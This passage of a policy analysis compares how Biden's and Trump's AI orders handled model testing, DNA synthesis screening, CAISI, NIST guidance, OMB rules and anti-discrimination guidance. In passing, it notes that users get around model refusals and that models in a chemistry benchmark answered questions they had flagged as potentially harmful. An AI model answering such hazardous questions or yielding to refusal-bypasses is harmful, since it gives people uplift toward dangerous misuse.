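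In one respect this gives the government more than Biden's scheme did, because Trump's officials can test a model themselves instead of receiving a company's account of its own tests. Testing for a capability also avoids a common objection to computing thresholds, that computing power is a poor proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and a smaller model can become more capable through further training or by spending longer on each answer. A fixed threshold will miss such models and catch large ones that are harmless. Biden's order told Commerce to update the thresholds for this reason, but updated thresholds would still have been only a proxy for danger.

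The classified threshold in Trump's rule also has a disadvantage, because a company has to ask whether it must report. Under Biden's rule, a company could work this out from its training plans, as in the example above.

In most other respects the review is narrower. It concerns cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not qualify. Under the proposed rule, the government would have learned of large training runs up to six months ahead, whereas it now gets access to models shortly before release. Order 14409 also does not provide for reports on computing clusters or the security of model weights, and companies can decline to take part in the review.

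The framework's terms are harder to assess because the White House kept them private. On 3 August 2026, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with industry the next day. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it is unclear whether the White House has released it since.

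By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Keeping the tests secret is easier to defend, since publishing them could help attackers or let companies train models to pass. Those risks don't explain why the rest of the framework should be secret, such as how a company takes part and how officials must protect what they receive. Supporters of revocation had worried that Biden's reporting requirements would put off newcomers, but rules known mainly to large firms could do so too.

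On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, including monitoring of what models can do. The plan comes closer than the June order to providing the general safety information that Biden wanted, and an outside auditor may catch problems that a company would leave out of its own report. But the commitment is a moral one with no legal penalty, and it does not cover developers that did not sign. Duball interprets it as a sign that the US will stick with self-regulation.

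### Screening of synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. Someone could misuse this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus, and AI could make it easier to work out what to order. In synthesis screening, sellers compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Many large sellers already did this voluntarily through an industry consortium founded in 2009.

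Section 4.4 of Biden's order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy only from sellers who followed it. This put pressure on sellers through their customers, so Biden did not need the Defense Production Act or a new power over the sellers. But a seller could still ignore the framework and serve buyers without federal grants.

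The office published the framework in April 2024. Sellers of DNA and RNA, and makers of machines that let laboratories produce their own, had to state that they screened orders and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records. At first they had to check stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The length was to fall to 50 in October 2026, which would make it harder to order a dangerous gene in short pieces and join them.

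The funding condition was due to start on 26 April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order that had called for it. On 5 May, Trump signed Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave the same White House office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

Trump supported screening and, on paper, wanted a stricter system than Biden's. In Order 14292 he kept Biden's aim of "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening and the use of research funding to achieve it, but added harsher penalties. Grant recipients who broke the rules could lose their funding at once and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. He also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal money, including proposals for legislation where the government lacked the power. In the AI action plan of July 2025, the White House again called for enforcement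 rather than reliance on sellers' own statements.

The office missed its deadline of 3 August 2025 for the revised framework and had still not published one by the end of that year. It is unclear whether one followed in 2026, or whether any agency enforced the 50-nucleotide standard from its original date that October. During the delay, laboratories and sellers had little reason to invest in meeting the 2024 standard, because the government had announced that it would change. Protection suffered even though the two administrations mostly agreed about what private firms should do, because the old rules lost force before new ones were ready.

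### What would show that voluntary arrangements work

For AI models, the most useful figure would be the share of covered frontier models that developers submitted before release, which the NSA could publish without revealing its tests. It would also help to know how long officials had each model and whether any developer delayed a release or added safeguards because of what the officials found. If a developer cooperates when a review has no drawbacks for it, that is weak evidence of what it would do when a rival is about to release first. For the September accord, comparable evidence would be published audits, including some with unfavorable findings, and an account of what the companies changed afterwards.

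None of this would replace the advance notice in Biden's scheme. A replacement would have to require companies to tell the government about large training runs months ahead and describe how they protect the model weights, whether or not a model had notable cyber capabilities.

Screening is easier to test, because researchers can place orders and see what arrives. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 sellers had shipped them. That was before the funding condition was due to start, when screening was largely voluntary. Repeating the experiment to compare sellers that follow a federal framework with those that do not would show how much the framework improves screening.

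## What continued at NIST and in other agencies

By December 2026, the Trump administration had expanded some of the work agencies began under Biden's AI order, rewritten some, and withdrawn the rest.

| Item | What it rested on | What happened | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department's existing powers | Became CAISI in June 2025 | Still testing models, under a third name |
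| AI 600-1 and SP 800-218A | NIST's existing powers; Biden's order set the deadlines | Outlasted the order | Voluntary guidance, no known withdrawal |
| AI Risk Management Framework | A 2020 statute | White House asked for cuts in July 2025 | Original still published, revision in progress |
| M-24-10, on using AI | Biden's order and two statutes | OMB issued M-25-21 in April 2025 | Replaced |
| M-24-18, on buying AI | Biden's order and a statute | OMB issued M-25-22 in April 2025 | Replaced |
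| Guidance on biased algorithms | Civil rights and consumer statutes | Agencies withdrew much of it during 2025 | Largely gone; the statutes remain |
| Homeland Security AI board | Biden's order and the Secretary's power to create committees | Department dismissed the members on 20 January 2025 | Ended |

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Biden's order assigned NIST work on safety guidelines and testing but did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, on 1 November 2023, and placed it inside NIST to do this work. Congress had already told NIST, in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, to develop measurements and standards for trustworthy AI. Trump could therefore revoke the order without abolishing the institute.

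The institute continued to make agreements after the revocation. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, released that October. The government chose the subject, and the questions concern processes that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

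Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's name and mission on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It was to focus on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, study foreign AI systems, and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies. The testing changed less than the institute's description. The old institute had also been concerned with individual rights, but its published tests of models in late 2024 had mostly covered cyber and biological capabilities, software skills and the strength of safeguards.

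The center took a third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is a directive of 29 September that, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026), changed the term federal agencies must use for AI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's main contact in government for testing.

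CAISI has signed more testing agreements since the revocation. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI renegotiated both to fit the new administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what a model can do. This matters because users sometimes get around a model's refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing.

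These agreements are voluntary, as they were under Biden. They gave the government direct access to models from five major developers. CAISI also has a role in the model review Trump ordered in June 2026. The people who expected the revocation to change little have so far been right about testing capacity.

### Publication, leadership and money

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking why in August. CAISI still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about evaluating "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could already do. Outsiders can examine some of the center's methods but not most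 of its recent results. It is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker, but withholding the reports also keeps the public from learning whether a model did badly or whether its developer fixed the problem.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cited a department official who said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary. Bennet also reported that Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still the center's acting head.

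The White House has meanwhile become more involved in the center's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quotes critics who fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings awkward for industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center influence and money. Outsiders would struggle to tell which is happening without published results.

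The center's most obvious weakness is its funding. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That matched each of the previous two years and was about an eighth of its British equivalent's budget. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the 2026 total nearer $15 million by adding part of a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it.

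The size of the staff is unclear, but the budget sets a rough limit. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, even if none of it went to computing.

The administration asked for $27 million for the center for fiscal year 2027. A bipartisan House bill would write the center into law with $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing that the center could use more resources because it competes with private companies for experts. The bill would also meet Thierer's demand that Congress, not the President,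 decide whether such a body should exist.

### NIST's guidance

NIST published its main guidance under the Biden AI order in July 2024. The generative AI profile, AI 600-1, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false answers given with confidence, leaks of private data, harmful bias and help with making weapons. It suggests about 200 actions to address these risks. One action for false answers is to check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release.

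The secure development profile, SP 800-218A, is for people who build or buy AI models. It extends NIST's advice on writing secure software to problems particular to AI. For example, it recommends checking training data for signs of tampering and controlling access to a model's weights.

Both documents are voluntary, so the revocation did not change whether anyone had to follow them. NIST did not withdraw either one in the year after the revocation, though it is unclear whether it has revised either since. NIST also finished some of the order's remaining work. In March 2025, six weeks after the revocation, it published the final guidelines on differential privacy that Biden's order had asked for. Differential privacy adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual.

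The AI Safety Institute issued a second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, five days before Trump took office. No final version had appeared by the end of 2025.

The Trump administration's clearest instruction on NIST guidance concerned the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published in January 2023, before Biden's order, to carry out the 2020 statute. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a NIST presentation from March 2026, lists this among the agency's tasks. The web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, but it still contains the original text.

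One predictable cut is the provision that asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risks. It is harder to predict what will happen to fairness, which the framework lists among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines partly as managing harmful bias. The Action Plan did not ask NIST to remove references to bias, and a system that works badly for some groups is inaccurate regardless of one's view of diversity programs. A revision that dropped bias testing would go well beyond the plan's instruction.

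Schlenoff's *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit* described NIST's plans to help federal agencies use the framework to carry out OMB's instructions on AI.

### The rules for federal use of AI

On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in the follow-up order, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22.

M-25-21 keeps much of M-24-10's structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, though the White House now stresses the officer's role in promoting AI. Large agencies need a governance board, and agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, which a 2022 statute requires in any case. M-25-21 merges M-24-10's separate categories for AI affecting people's rights and AI affecting their safety into a single "high-impact" category. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet minimum practices unless it has a waiver.

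Under M-24-10, an agency that used a model to help decide who received disability benefits, for example, had to assess the likely effects, test the model in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation, train staff and monitor the results. It also had to check whether the model treated some groups worse than others, reduce any unjustified disparities, and consult the communities affected. If the model contributed to a refusal, the agency had to tell the applicant and offer human review. Where practicable, applicants could choose to have a person handle the case from the start.

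M-25-21 keeps the requirements for impact assessments, testing before use, monitoring, training and human oversight. Agencies must still consider effects on civil rights and seek feedback from users and the public, and a refused applicant should still be able to appeal to a person. But the memo drops the separate duty to look for disparities between groups, the notice of an adverse AI decision and the chance to opt out. The loss of notice weakens the appeal, because applicants who don't know that a model was involved are less likely to question its output.

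The timing also weakened protection for applicants. Agencies had to meet the old minimum practices by 1 December 2024 unless OMB granted an extension, but M-25-21 gave them until April 2026 to meet the new ones. For a year, an agency could therefore run a high-impact system without having completed the required safeguards. Venkatasubramanian's warning about losing all protection was closest to true during that year.

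The two purchasing memoranda differ less. In both, OMB wanted agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, keep control of their data and write risk management into contracts. M-25-22 adds a preference for American AI and drops separate sections on biometric systems and generative AI. A larger change to purchasing came in July 2025, when Trump issued a new order requiring agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". That order did not result from the revocation.

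### Guidance on biased algorithms

Agencies withdrew guidance on discrimination faster than anything else:

- In late January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) took down its advice on hiring software. One document, from 2022, concerned disabled applicants, and another, from 2023, concerned race, sex and other characteristics.
- At about the same time, the Labor Department removed its April 2024 guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring.
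- In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one from 2024 on employers' use of algorithmic scores for workers.
- In September 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development withdrew guidance from 2024 on tenant screening and on targeted housing advertisements.

The Labor and Housing documents came directly from Biden's order. The EEOC's did not, because both were older than the order.

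Discrimination remains illegal after agencies withdraw their guidance, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers hiring, the Fair Housing Act covers housing and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. But employers lost an official explanation of how to comply. The EEOC's 2023 document, for example, applied a rule of thumb from 1978 to software. Under that rule, an employer should look for a problem if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. A program that passes 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants falls below that threshold, because the women's rate is half the men's.

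Trump's later decision on "disparate impact" rules matters more than the missing documents. On 23 April 2025, he told agencies to give low priority to enforcing these rules, under which a practice can be illegal because it disproportionately harms one group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Most complaints about biased algorithms allege disparate impact, since few developers set out to discriminate. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September.

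Private lawsuits remain possible. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants over 40 to proceed together against Workday, a hiring software company, with a claim that its tools disproportionately screened them out. Such cases are slow and expensive, though. An applicant also rarely knows how a program ranked everyone else, while a federal investigator can demand that information before anyone sues.

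One binding health department requirement fared better than the guidance and took effect on schedule in May 2025. Issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act, it directed hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools that support decisions about patients.

### The Homeland Security board

Biden's order required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The department named 22 members in April 2024, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with public officials, academics and civil rights leaders. Givens, who later called the order's work "completed", was also a member.

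The board had no power over companies. The department used its advice to publish a voluntary framework in November 2024 that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The framework recommended, for instance, that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and that infrastructure operators keep people involved in decisions that could interrupt essential services.

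On 20 January 2025, the department's acting secretary ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the board. The revocation removed the instruction to have a board on the same day, so either act alone would probably have ended it. The closest thing to a successor is a proposed center for sharing information about AI threats, where infrastructure operators would report attacks and receive warnings. Its purpose is narrower than the board's because it would not advise operators on how to use AI safely.

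### What the revocation caused

The administration could legally have made most of these changes without revoking Biden's order. Lutnick could have renamed the institute, the EEOC could have taken down its guidance, and the White House could have asked NIST to edit the risk framework.

OMB's memoranda are the exception. Section 10.1 of Biden's order listed practices for OMB to include, where appropriate, in its rules for risky uses of AI. These included assessing and reducing disparities and giving notice that an agency was using AI, both of which M-25-21 leaves out. The revocation removed the instruction to include them, and three days later Trump's follow-up order told OMB to rewrite the memoranda.

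The rescission order's instruction on DEI may also have contributed to the withdrawal of guidance on bias, and other orders from the same week encouraged it too. This would explain why the EEOC removed documents that had never depended on Biden's AI order.

Three more large developers agreed to testing after the revocation, so its supporters can fairly say that the government did not need Biden's order to test advanced models. But the agreements had been voluntary from the start, and the later ones came as the administration grew worried about cyberattacks, so supporters cannot credit the revocation for them.

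Critics correctly predicted that officials would use the review to roll back protections, especially those against discrimination. That prediction does not fit the testing center well, because the administration gave it more work. The center's main problems in late 2026 were secrecy, unstable leadership and a budget that had been just as small under Biden.

Those who expected little to change were right about testing and the basic system for governing federal AI. But they put too much weight on agencies having finished their documents. Officials could quickly delete finished guidance, and they deleted the guidance on hiring software within about a week.
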